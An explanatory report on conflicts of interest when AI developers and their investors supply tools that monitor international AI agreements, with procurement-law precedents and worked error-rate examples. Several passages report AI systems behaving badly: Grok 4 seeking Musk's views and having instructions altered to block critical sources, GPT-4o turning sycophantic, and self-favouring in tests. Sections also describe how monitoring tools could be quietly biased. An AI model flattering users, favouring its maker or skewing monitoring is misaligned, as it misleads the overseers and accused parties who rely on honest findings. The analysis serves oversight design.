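# Conflicts of interest when AI firms supply the tools that monitor AI agreements

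## AI agreements, monitoring tools and the basic terms

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would limit how states and companies build or use AI systems, and someone would have to check that they comply. AI tools would probably do much of the checking, because the evidence includes too many satellite images, shipping records and technical logs for most teams of analysts to read. The best of these tools come from the companies that an agreement would limit, or from those companies' rivals.

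Suppose two states agree that no company on their territory will train an AI model above a certain size. A year later, one state suspects that a company in the other has broken the cap. Its analysts run satellite images of a new data centre, export records for computer chips and some electricity figures through an AI model, which flags the site as a probable breach. The firm that supplied this model competes with the accused company and would gain if that company had to stop training for six months. The flag may well be right, but the accused state will immediately point to the rivalry. If the accusing state has not prepared for this, it can only reply that it trusts its supplier.

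The accused company in this case is a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. It is also a monitored party, a state or company whose conduct the agreement limits. The agency weighing the evidence is the monitoring body. The model it uses is a monitoring tool, and the rival that built the model is the supplier. The flag is an alert, a signal that a case may be a violation. Only the monitoring body can turn an alert into a finding, its official judgment that a party did or did not comply.

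### What an agreement could limit

The cap in this example applies to training compute, the total number of calculations used to make a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses such a cap as one of its test cases, partly because the size of a training run sometimes tracks the risk from the finished model and partly because verification can be divided into clear steps. A verifier locates the AI chips, rules out the facilities that could not support a large run, and checks that the remaining ones are not carrying one out. A limit on training therefore soon leads to rules about who must declare chips and data centres, who may count them, and whether they may be moved.

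Other rules would apply to finished models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule requiring developers to test how far a new frontier model widens access to weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing it at scale. The verifier would have to confirm that the tested model is the one customers later use. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make a more sweeping proposal, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict both dangerous AI research and the scale of training.

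Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's work into two tasks, whatever the rule. The verifier must confirm that the operator has accurately declared its uses of AI chips, and that no undeclared uses exist in known or hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues also warn that a technical rule can be perfectly verifiable and still miss its purpose, since a model trained with fewer than the permitted number of operations may still be dangerous.

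### What exists in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no binding AI agreement with a verification regime exists. The closest equivalents are a few understandings between the United States and China. The oldest, from November 2024, concerns AI in nuclear command and control. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, proposed building on it with official talks about military AI. The May 2026 summit in Beijing led to a broader government dialogue. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* warned that concerns about access and verification, among other things, could easily disrupt that dialogue.

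China and the US agreed in September to open a channel for AI incidents, and both confirmed it in public statements, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. ("Super intelligence" is the two leaders' term for AI in general.) Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what either side would have to tell the other. Such a channel carries what a government decides to send and gives neither side a right to check for itself.

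In November, before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, he announced that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) relies on Bessent's own description of the understanding. A week later, neither government had explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

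It would be rash to infer a monitoring regime from any of this. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said in September that the dialogue must not drift toward global governance. Still, experts from both countries are working on the technical side. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) discusses how the two states could turn governance goals into claims that each can check, and says that practical arrangements will need more research and testing. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, which builds verification hardware and so has its own stake. Through their request, the developers are already helping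 to shape demand for tools that would monitor them.

### Three kinds of monitoring tool

Models that read images and documents are the most familiar kind. An analyst supplies satellite pictures, customs declarations, company filings or interview transcripts, and the model returns a summary, an estimate or an alert. These models can detect only what the evidence shows. Baker and colleagues class satellite images and open-source information as supplements, less robust than the main methods they describe. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centres, because covert sites may be hard to detect and many smaller sites can now share one training run. An alert from this kind of model is usually a reason to examine a site more closely, but it is seldom conclusive.

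Platforms that join data from many sources do a less visible job. A platform might match a chip shipment to a holding company, the holding company to a building, and the building to a power contract, then rank the building against several hundred others. Each match involves a small judgment that could be wrong. If the software wrongly treats two companies as unrelated, it never counts their chips together, and an analyst who sees only the final ranking has no reason to suspect an error.

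Other monitoring tools are measuring devices and software inside the data centres. Baker and colleagues describe security features built into AI chips that could log what the chips do, network taps that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that record physical quantities such as power use. The readings are used in compute accounting, in which the operator keeps a register of what its chips did and the verifier tests it, for instance by re-running a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. If the register passes, the verifier checks whether the chip time it leaves unexplained would be enough for a violation.

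A site with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours available over 90 days. If the verifier can confirm 20 million of them, the risk depends on whether a forbidden run would fit into the remaining 1.6 million. Even if one site's remainder is too small for such a run, the combined remainder of ten sites may be large enough. This is one reason the devices and the data-joining platforms have to be used together.

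Most of this equipment is immature. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the approaches they surveyed needed years of research and development. Baker and colleagues expect the chip-based and device-based methods to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress, and they list untrusted suppliers among the problems with on-chip features. Pilots have since begun. Amodo is fitting network taps to a rack of Nvidia chips, and a start-up, Lucid Computing, runs a testbed in which a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes all the results, including failures. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration in which a non-profit, a government institute and a frontier developer ran mutually inspected code on one another's private data without revealing the data. He thinks the underlying technology is probably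 good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it to withstand a determined attempt by the United States or China to break it.

### Intelligence agencies and treaty inspectors

A state can gather evidence about another state without its permission. Baker and colleagues count national intelligence among their main methods, noting that it has precedents and that a state may be able to do it alone. But outsiders find the results hard to check. An agency that relies on a secret tool can persuade its own ministers, but it will struggle to persuade anyone else without revealing how the tool works or where the data came from.

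Treaty inspectors work with the consent of the inspected state and can visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart note that governments could begin such inspections immediately, given access, and that access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. In return, the inspected state will want a say in the tools. For an intelligence agency, the main risk from a supplier's conflict of interest is that the agency will mislead itself. A treaty body faces the same risk and must also satisfy a party that is looking for grounds to reject the finding.

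Harack argues that software has an advantage over human inspectors here, because all sides can examine every byte of the code and confirm that it keeps only what the job requires. That holds for a short program that compares two logs, but not for a large AI model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical parameters that nobody can read like lines of code. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a mutually trusted AI system could one day evaluate other models without exposing their secrets, though they say this would need favourable developments in the technology. Two rival states would also have to agree on who builds it. Harack also points out a risk of openness, since a monitored party that knows the tests in detail can prepare for them and pass while defeating their purpose.

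### Conflict of interest, shading and lock-in

A supplier has a conflict of interest when the result of a review could help or harm it for reasons unrelated to the result's accuracy. The conflict exists from the day the contract begins, even if the supplier does nothing wrong. A judge who owns shares in a company steps aside from that company's case, and people don't take this as evidence of corruption. Similarly, the rival's model in the opening case may be entirely accurate. Ownership records, sales contracts and investment ties are enough to establish the conflict, and a buyer can check them before the tool produces any alerts.

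The buyer fears that a conflict of interest may lead to shading, which is any shift in a tool's output towards its supplier's interest, whether or not anyone intended it. Only the outputs can show shading, so it is much harder to establish than a conflict. The accused state will wrongly treat the conflict as proof of shading, while the supplier will wrongly treat the lack of proof as if it removed the conflict.

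Vendor lock-in is dependence on one supplier that makes leaving slow, expensive or impossible. Lock-in alone does not show whether a tool is accurate. It matters because a monitoring body that discovers a conflict of interest, or even shading, may find that its archive, staff training and reporting systems all rely on the tool it now distrusts.

### An unbiased tool in numbers

Two rates describe how well a tool performs. The detection rate is the share of violations that it flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of compliant cases that it flags. The two rates are percentages of different groups, and compliant cases normally far outnumber violations.

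Imagine a monitoring body that reviews 500 sites a year, of which 10 are really in violation. Its tool has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, and it treats every company alike. The figures are invented, since no regime exists that could supply real ones. On average, a year looks like this:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real violation | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Compliant site | 9.8 | 480.2 | 490 |
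| Total | 18.8 | 481.2 | 500 |

The tool catches 9 of the 10 violations. It also flags 2% of the 490 compliant sites, which adds about 9.8 false alerts. About 48% of its alerts (9 of 18.8) are therefore correct, even though the tool is unbiased and has respectable scores. If a flagged company denies a violation, the alert alone leaves about an even chance that the company is telling the truth.

That share depends on how common cheating is. With 50 violators among the 500 sites, the same tool would produce 45 true alerts and 9 false ones, so 83% of its alerts would be right. With only 2 violators, the share would drop to about 15%. The monitoring body does not know which case is closer to the truth, because it is still trying to find out how many violators there are. The detection rate is also uncertain, because a state that carefully hides its training runs will be harder to catch than the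 examples on which the supplier tested the tool.

A single accuracy score is no help in judging a monitoring tool, though it is the figure a sales brochure is most likely to give. This tool gives the right answer in about 489 of 500 reviews, or 97.8%. A tool that never raised an alert would catch nobody, yet it would be right in 490 of the 500, or 98%.

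## Listing a supplier's interests before buying

Before choosing a monitoring tool, a buyer can record the supplier's conflicts of interest in an interest register. This is a dated list of every relationship that could make one finding more profitable for the supplier than another. Each entry should state the relationship, its size, the document that proves it and the finding that would benefit the supplier. An analyst needs that last item to decide which alerts to check again.

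### Six questions about the supplier

1. Does the agreement limit the supplier itself? A frontier developer that sells a monitoring tool will sooner or later supply the tool that reviews its own data centres.
2. Does it compete with a monitored party? The answer should cover products in development as well as those on sale.
3. Does it own part of a monitored party, or does a monitored party own part of it? Shares without votes count, and so do loans that the lender can convert into shares. They may give no control, but their value still depends on the company's fortunes.
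4. Does it sell to a monitored party or buy from one? The entry should say when the contract ends and whether the customer must keep paying during a forced pause.
5. Can one state give it orders? Relevant facts include where the firm has its headquarters, which laws apply to its data and how much it earns from that government.
6. Would it gain or lose from the agreement itself? A cap on training compute could reduce chip sales, while a maker of verification hardware such as Amodo would gain customers from the same cap.

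For the fifth question, the register should list softer ties to governments as well as legal obligations. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support state intelligence work, and the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel technology companies to hand over data held abroad. One example of a softer tie is the Pentagon's approval, in August 2026, of an OpenAI product for unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Another is the National Security Agency's key role in the US government's voluntary model testing (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). A Chinese official assessing the tool would list both, although neither shows that Washington can dictate what a model reports about a Chinese data centre.

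A buyer also has to list the interests of the firms its supplier relies on. A small analytics company with no AI interests of its own may build its tool on a frontier developer's model and run it in a cloud whose owner holds shares in another developer. The list then needs entries for the analytics company, the model's developer and the cloud's owner.

### Why the buyer must gather the facts

Suppliers should answer the six questions in writing, but the buyer has to check the answers independently. The best-known warning is *Protests of OCHAMPUS Contract Award for Managed Health Care* (1995), a ruling by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit agency, which decides complaints from losing bidders for federal contracts. Lawyers call the case Aetna, after one of the losing bidders.

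A military health agency hired a consultancy, Lewin-VHI, to help evaluate bids for a contract worth more than $2.5 billion. The winning bidder planned to give Lewin-VHI's sister company a subcontract worth about $183 million. To deal with the conflict, the agency relied on a plan that the corporate group's own lawyer had drafted. The plan left out the value of the subcontract and stated that the sister companies shared no officers, when they had the same corporate secretary and three of the four directors on their boards were the same people.

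GAO found no evidence of bad faith, but held that a conflicted firm should never decide how to describe and resolve its own conflict, however honest its staff. It recommended that the agency terminate the contract. It also rejected the argument that the losing bidders had to show biased scoring. The bidders needed hard facts to prove that the conflict existed, and GAO then presumed harm unless the agency had dealt with the conflict.

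That presumption suits a monitoring body because shading is hard to prove. But GAO had to decide only whether the contract award could stand, not whether Lewin-VHI's cost estimates were right.

Some ties are too small or remote to matter. GAO made an exception for trivial conflicts, and in a later case involving L-3 Services, it found one set of business relationships too remote to impair a firm's objectivity. A challenge to a partnership between a winning bidder and a company that advised on the bids also failed, according to PubKGroup's *Partnership Between Awardee and Company Advising Agency on Evaluation*. A monitoring body should still record minor ties and explain why it considers them minor, because the accused party may find unrecorded ties later and present the omission as concealment.

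### Three classes of conflict in US procurement law

The main US rules are in Subpart 9.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which covers organisational conflicts of interest, meaning those of a firm as a whole rather than one employee. In its Aetna decision, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) sorted these conflicts into three classes: unequal access to information, biased ground rules and impaired objectivity.

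A proposal in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025) would have written the three classes into the regulation. The government has since begun a wider rewrite of its procurement rules without adopting that proposal, but plans to issue a policy later, according to Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*. The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 9* has required defence buyers to use the rewritten Part 9 since 17 February 2026. The rewritten conflict rules match the codified text of March 2026 almost word for word, so the older GAO decisions remain a good guide.

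Unequal access to information arises when work on one government contract gives a firm non-public information that could help it win another. Suppose a company hosts the model that reads chip registers for a treaty body. Its engineers would learn which kinds of evidence the inspectors struggle with, and the company could use that knowledge in its next bid. This conflict can exist even if the tool's alerts are accurate. The timing of safeguards matters a great deal. In the L-3 Services case, GAO found that the agency received draft plans for protecting sensitive information only after the work was over.

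A firm creates biased ground rules when it shapes the requirements for a contract that it may later seek. A maker of network taps, for example, might help a treaty body write the accuracy standard for taps and set it at a level that its own device meets but a rival's does not. The Federal Acquisition Regulation normally bars a firm that prepares the work statement for a system from supplying that system. But it makes exceptions for a firm that is the only source, for a firm that took part in development and design, and for work statements that several contractors helped prepare. Because AI verification is a young field, these exceptions could cover many of the firms able to write a standard.

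Impaired objectivity means that a contractor's other interests could bias the judgment the government is paying for. A clear example would be a frontier developer whose model assesses both the developer's own data centres and those of its rivals. The closest precedent is GAO's *PURVIS Systems, Inc* (2004). The US Navy had hired Northrop Grumman to help assess how well undersea warfare systems performed in exercises at sea. The company had made 12 of the 59 systems on its list, and four other manufacturers had made at least 30 of the rest. GAO saw a risk of bias in favour of the company's own systems and a separate risk of bias against competing ones.

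The Navy replied that the contractor would only take measurements, and that numbers are inherently objective. But GAO found from the list of tasks that the contractor would also draft test scenarios, select measures of effectiveness and assess how well sensors worked. Suppliers of power meters and network taps will probably make the Navy's argument, and with a better case, since a sealed meter leaves less room for judgment than a team of analysts. Someone still has to choose the threshold for an alert and decide how to treat missing readings, though, and a supplier that makes those choices is doing more than measuring.

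Two other precedents are closer to regulation. In 2004 GAO faulted the Environmental Protection Agency for choosing a contractor without considering that the contractor's own activities were subject to environmental rules. In an example in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a contractor that helps a regulator build a system for evaluating licence applications should not advise any applicant during the work or for a reasonable time afterwards. A frontier developer that built such a system for AI licences would have a more serious conflict, because it would be an applicant itself.

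US procurement law is only a partial model for treaty monitoring, because it protects the US government and the firms that bid for its contracts and gives no rights to a foreign company accused on the basis of a badly chosen tool. GAO learns of most conflicts from losing bidders, who have a reason to complain. A monitored party would have an even stronger reason, so a treaty body would have to decide whether monitored parties could challenge its choice of supplier and who would hear the challenge.

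### Avoid, neutralise, mitigate or waive

US contracting officers must identify potential conflicts as early as possible, and avoid, neutralise or mitigate the significant ones before awarding a contract. The Federal Acquisition Regulation does not define these three terms separately, and in practice they overlap.

A monitoring body could avoid a conflict by excluding frontier developers from bidding, or by buying only raw images so that the supplier makes no judgments. The 2025 proposal in the Federal Register also suggested taking advice from several contractors so that the government does not rely on one. A restriction with a fixed end date can often neutralise a conflict. For example, a supplier might agree not to sell compliance advice to monitored parties during the contract and for two years afterwards.

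Mitigation reduces the risk from a conflict of interest but leaves the conflict in place. Companies often offer a firewall, which separates the staff working for the government from the rest of the firm. In Aetna, GAO called this "virtually irrelevant" to impaired objectivity, because the interest belongs to the company and not to the separated staff. If Google supplied a monitoring tool, a firewall could keep rivals' data away from the team that builds its Gemini models, but Google would still profit from some findings and lose from others.

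Giving the conflicted work to a different company can succeed, as two decisions from 2006 illustrate. A US defence agency had hired a manufacturer of radio equipment to help manage the radio spectrum, which involved judgments that could affect sales of its own, its competitors' and its customers' products. The manufacturer proposed to hand those judgments to a subcontractor. In January, GAO rejected the plan because it relied on an assessment that understated the conflict, according to Crowell & Moring's *Mitigation Plan Doesn't Always Heal OCI* (2006). The agency then in effect drew up an interest register, documenting the relevant products of the manufacturer and its competitors and identifying the manufacturer's customers. In September, GAO accepted a plan that again used subcontractors behind firewalls (*Alion Science & Technology Corporation*, 2006). The remedy was much the same, but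 by then the agency knew which work it had to hand over.

A waiver allows the purchase despite the conflict. A written request must state the extent of the conflict, and the head of the agency or a senior designee must approve it. A monitoring body may well need this option, since every firm with a good enough tool could have a conflict. Publishing the waiver is uncomfortable, but it is better than letting the accused party reveal the conflict after an alert.

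GAO gives officials a lot of room in these decisions, and Inside Government Contracts' *A Tale of Two Impaired Objectivity Investigations* (2025) describes such inquiries as highly discretionary. But officials still have to think the problem through. In *A Square Group, LLC* (2024), GAO upheld a complaint because the agency had not reasonably considered the winning bidder's mitigation strategy. By January 2026, GAO had upheld three impaired-objectivity complaints in six months, according to Ward & Berry's *Protests Based on Impaired Objectivity Organizational Conflict of Interests* (2026).

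Treaty drafters should be careful about borrowing from the 2025 proposal. Its examples are useful, including one of a contractor that supports enforcement while representing the parties under investigation. But the Federal Register text would have exempted contracts for commercial products, as well as subcontracts for commercial products or services. If an analytics firm had built its tool on a frontier developer's standard model, the conflict rules might therefore not have covered that developer.

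### Entries for real firms

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 produced unusually good evidence for a register. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports, from the final prospectus, that Amazon holds 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%. The shares carry no votes, so neither investor can use them to direct Anthropic, but at the offer price they were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion. A finding that cut Anthropic's share price by 10% would cost Amazon about $16 billion on paper and Google about $15 billion. Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if it converted them all, so a register that listed only its existing shares would omit roughly $128 billion of exposure.

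Google and Amazon, both investors in Anthropic, also compete with it, rent it computing capacity and resell its models. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, "regardless of actual usage". Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). A long pause in training might therefore help Google in some ways and hurt it in others, through its shares in Anthropic, its funding terms and the success of its own models. In its filing, Anthropic calls the resulting conflicts "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

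Microsoft has ties to two rival developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft said it held roughly 27% of the new company. Microsoft later joined a $26 billion purchase of Anthropic shares by chip and cloud companies, to which Google and Nvidia each committed $10 billion, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026).

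SpaceX would need an entry under almost every question. In February 2026 it took over xAI, the frontier developer that makes the Grok models. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that SpaceX also rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month under an agreement that runs to May 2029. Reuters reported in 2024 that SpaceX was building a network of spy satellites for the US National Reconnaissance Office. If government analysts control and interpret the images, SpaceX has little chance to influence an alert. The entry should therefore record what the company can see or change, as well as what it built.

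Nvidia sells chips to most of the companies that a compute cap would limit. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had also developed software, optional for customers, that could indicate which country a chip was operating in. A monitoring body that used this software to look for smuggled chips would be relying on the company that had sold them.

The satellite company Planet also has ties to AI developers, though it may look like a neutral source of images. In March 2025 it announced that it would use Anthropic's Claude models to analyse its imagery. Google took a stake in Planet in 2017, and the two companies announced in November 2025 that they would test Google's AI chips in orbit. Company announcements and press reports this old are enough to start an entry, but a buyer should check current filings before relying on them.

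### Which findings would help the supplier

The next table lists jobs that these firms might do for a monitoring body and the results that would help or hurt them. The entries are inferences from commercial ties, not evidence of how any of the firms would behave.

| Supplier | Possible job | Would gain from | Would lose from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google or Amazon | Reporting on training runs in its cloud | A violation by a rival in which it has no stake | A violation of its own |
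| Microsoft | Reporting on training runs in its cloud | A violation by a developer outside its investments | A long halt at OpenAI |
| SpaceX | Building satellites or supplying images | A violation by a competitor of xAI | A violation by xAI, or a halt that ends Anthropic's rent |
| Nvidia | Locating chips | A finding that customers' chips are where they should be | Proof of large-scale smuggling, or a lower compute cap |
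| Planet | Supplying and analysing images | Open cases that require repeated images | A violation by Google or Anthropic |

A supplier may have more to gain from clearing itself than from accusing a rival, though accusing a rival is the more obvious temptation. US procurement rules already ban contracts with entities involved in violations of arms control agreements with the United States, as shown in model text from the Department of Energy (2025). Under later text from the Department of Energy (2026), officials may exclude a company from federal contracts for at least two years if it falsely certifies that it meets this requirement. No one knows whether an AI agreement would fall under these rules. If it did, a developer that sold monitoring tools to the US government could lose much of its other federal business after a finding against it. The developer would also have an incentive, though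 a weaker one, to avoid findings against a large customer.

A supplier that dislikes the agreement could also make monitoring look unreliable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's filing as making self-improving AI central to its business plan, while supporting a slowdown only if the whole industry joins it. A company in that position might gain from an agreement that slowed everyone equally but lose from one that banned self-improving systems. The buyer therefore has to ask how the agreement's actual terms would affect the supplier, and ask again whenever those terms change.

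Such a supplier could weaken trust in the tool without singling out any company. In the earlier example of 500 sites, about 48% of the unbiased tool's alerts were right. If its false-alarm rate rose from 2% to 6% for every company, that share would fall to about 23%. Governments might soon stop believing the alerts, even though a comparison between companies would reveal no favouritism.

A supplier's opposing interests do not cancel out, so the register should list each one separately. For example, a violation by Anthropic could reduce the value of Google's shares in Anthropic, but it could also help Google sell Gemini. Nobody outside Google can say which effect its managers would care about more, so the register should mark the overall direction of Google's bias as uncertain.

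### Access to rivals' secrets

A supplier can harm a competitor even if all of its tool's alerts and findings are accurate. To check a training cap, a monitoring tool may need to read chip counts, power records and the dates of planned runs. A developer that learned from this data that a rival would start an unusually large run in March could launch its own product earlier or buy up scarce chips.

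Cloud companies are a particular concern because several of them build models that compete with their customers' models. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system in which developers would notify a government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and companies that rent out computing capacity would verify the notice before granting access. This is practical because these companies control the machines. But Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic already warns investors that its cloud providers may learn things about its operations that could help them compete with it. A monitoring role would give those providers an official reason to ask for more information.

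The Federal Acquisition Regulation has a useful rule for this harm. A contractor that sees other companies' proprietary information while advising the government must sign agreements with those companies to protect the information for as long as it remains proprietary and to use it only for the purpose they supplied it for. The contracting officer must obtain copies of the agreements. For an AI supplier, the agreement should explicitly forbid using the data to train or improve models, since information used in training would be hard to trace or remove. Firewalls are worth having here, unlike in cases of impaired objectivity, because the risk is that information will move between teams.

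Keeping secrets from the supplier altogether is safer still. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests confidential computing, a chip feature for running agreed code on private data. Harack describes a demonstration of this, and the Board shares his doubts about whether it can withstand attacks by a state. Some secrets will still reach suppliers, so the register needs a separate entry for what data each supplier can see, which competitors the data concerns and how long it will remain sensitive.

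## How a supplier's interest can change a finding

A supplier could influence a finding without falsifying anything, by shifting one of the tool's error rates a few percentage points for only some companies. Ordinary engineering choices could cause the same shift by accident.

### Two biased versions of the tool

The unbiased tool in the earlier example caught 9 of the 10 violations among 500 sites and raised about 10 false alerts. Now suppose the supplier's competitors own all 500 sites and the tool's false-alarm rate is 5% instead of 2%. It still catches 9 violations but raises about 25 false alerts, so only 27% of its alerts are correct.

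If all the sites belong to the supplier or its allies, the bias is more likely to lower the detection rate. If the rate drops from 90% to 60%, the tool misses 4 of every 10 violations instead of 1. Missed violations are harder to notice than false alarms, because a company that escapes an alert has no reason to complain.

A real monitoring body would review both groups with the same tool. If the supplier's side owns 100 of the sites and commits 2 of the violations, the two biases together produce these averages:

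| | Supplier's side (100 sites) | Rivals (400 sites) |
|---|---|---|
| Real violations | 2 | 8 |
| Violations caught | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| Violations missed | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| False alerts | 2.0 | 19.6 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 38% | 27% |

Over all 500 reviews, this tool still gives the right answer 95.4% of the time, compared with 97.8% for the unbiased one. Its leniency towards the supplier's side is very hard to notice in a single year because it adds an average of only 0.6 missed violations.

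### Training examples, definitions and thresholds

A supplier chooses the examples from which a tool learns to tell violations from normal activity. A frontier developer has detailed records from its own data centres, including the innocent reasons for odd readings, such as a cooling failure or a chip test, but it knows its rivals' sites mostly from the outside. A tool trained on these records may treat the developer's own odd readings as harmless and flag similar ones at a rival, even if nobody intended this. A dishonest supplier could get the same result by leaving out its own doubtful cases or labelling a rival's as violations. In both cases, an auditor can find the imbalance in the training set if the supplier has recorded where each example came from and who labelled it, but may need internal messages to learn why it arose.

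A supplier's influence is harder to trace in general-purpose models because they learn from vast amounts of text. In *Corporate Loyalty*, a study of how models discuss their makers' scandals, Finke and Casper (2026) suggest that a company could unintentionally pass on a favourable view of itself, for instance by training a model on its employees' internal writing.

Someone must also define what counts as suspicious. A rule might flag any site that draws more than 90% of its maximum power for 30 days. A developer that spreads its training runs over several sites might rarely trigger this rule, while a rival that trains at one large site would trigger it often. The developer's engineers could write such a rule in good faith, because their own way of working seems normal to them, or to protect their employer. An outsider can compare a written rule with how each company trains its models, but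 can't do this if the tool learned the pattern from examples, because there is no written rule to examine.

Many tools then give each site a score and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more violations but also causes more false alerts. The supplier could lower the threshold for rivals and defend the change as caution. Suppose the scores of violators and compliant sites follow two bell curves of equal width, placed so that the original threshold produces the original rates. If the supplier lowers the threshold for rivals until the false-alarm rate reaches 5%, the detection rate rises to about 95%.

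Raising the threshold for the supplier's own side can make the tool score better than an unbiased one even though it misses more violations. When the detection rate falls to 60%, the false-alarm rate is only about 0.1%. In a review of 500 sites, all on the supplier's side, the tool would miss 4 of the 10 violations. Yet about 92% of its alerts would be right, and it would give the right answer 99% of the time, both higher than the unbiased tool's figures.

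A supplier can set a lenient threshold for itself on purpose, or it can tune a single threshold on its own sites without realising that it works badly elsewhere. The threshold is usually a number in a configuration file, so a log can record who changed it and when. A separate threshold for one named company would be hard to explain as an accident.

### Ranking, summaries and refusals

Even when a tool processes the evidence correctly, it can bias a finding through how it ranks sites and summarizes evidence. If analysts have time to examine 30 sites a month, they won't examine a site that drops from 20th to 60th place, even though the tool has reported nothing false. A summary can describe the same power reading as "unexplained" or "consistent with maintenance". The supplier might have adjusted the ranking deliberately, or the tool might rank rivals higher because the supplier has collected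 more documents about them. Analysts can look for this bias in a log of everything the tool retrieved, and in what order, together with the original documents. If they keep only the summary, they cannot reconstruct what it left out.

In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched the internet for Musk's views before giving an opinion, as The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025) reported. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced the behaviour on the first attempt by asking the model for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict. In another test on that conflict, 54 of the 64 citations referred to Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025).

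xAI's explanation was that the model, when a user asked what it "thought", inferred that it should align itself with xAI or Musk. The company changed the model's standing instructions within days, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). If that explanation is right, the lean was unintended. An earlier case looks more deliberate. As Finke and Casper recount, xAI's head of engineering said that someone had modified Grok's instructions to block sources that mentioned Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Users could detect the Grok 4 behaviour because the searches were visible. A model that had absorbed the same preference in training could have given the same answers without a search.

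A supplier's interest can also change a finding less obviously, through refusals. Suppliers write usage rules under which a model refuses certain work, perhaps the analysis of leaked files or of material about network intrusions. A rule meant to prevent crime could block legitimate evidence of a violation, or a supplier could word a rule to shield its own confidential records. A refusal is easy to see if the software records it as one, but it looks like a clean result if the software records it as "no alert". Suppose a tool with a 90% detection rate refuses to read the evidence in one of every three violations on the supplier's side. Its effective detection rate for that side drops to 60%, even though it is just as accurate on the evidence it does read.

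A supplier's interest can affect the findings even when its model honestly refuses to judge the supplier. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic report on automated testing, describes tests that gave Claude models subjective decisions in which one option was tied to the model itself. When Claude Sonnet 4 had more room to reason, it favoured itself less often, mainly because it recognised the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option. If a supplier's model did this in monitoring work, the monitoring body would have no assessment of that company and would have to get one elsewhere.

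### Updates and advice from the supplier's staff

A supplier can change a hosted tool overnight without changing its name. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably sycophantic (too ready to flatter and agree). Willison quotes the company's explanation that several changes had each looked beneficial but may together have caused the problem. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, expert testers had said that the model "felt slightly off", but OpenAI launched it because users who tried it responded well. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* criticises companies for regularly announcing a better model under an unchanged name without explaining what is different.

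GPT-4o became sycophantic, apparently without OpenAI intending it. A similar shift would matter in monitoring because an analyst who already suspects a company might ask leading questions, and a sycophantic model would tend to agree. A supplier acting in bad faith could also time an update to take effect just before a review of its own sites. To trace either kind of change, the monitoring body needs the version number of the model behind each alert and a working copy of the old version. If the supplier has deleted that version, nobody can establish what it would have reported.

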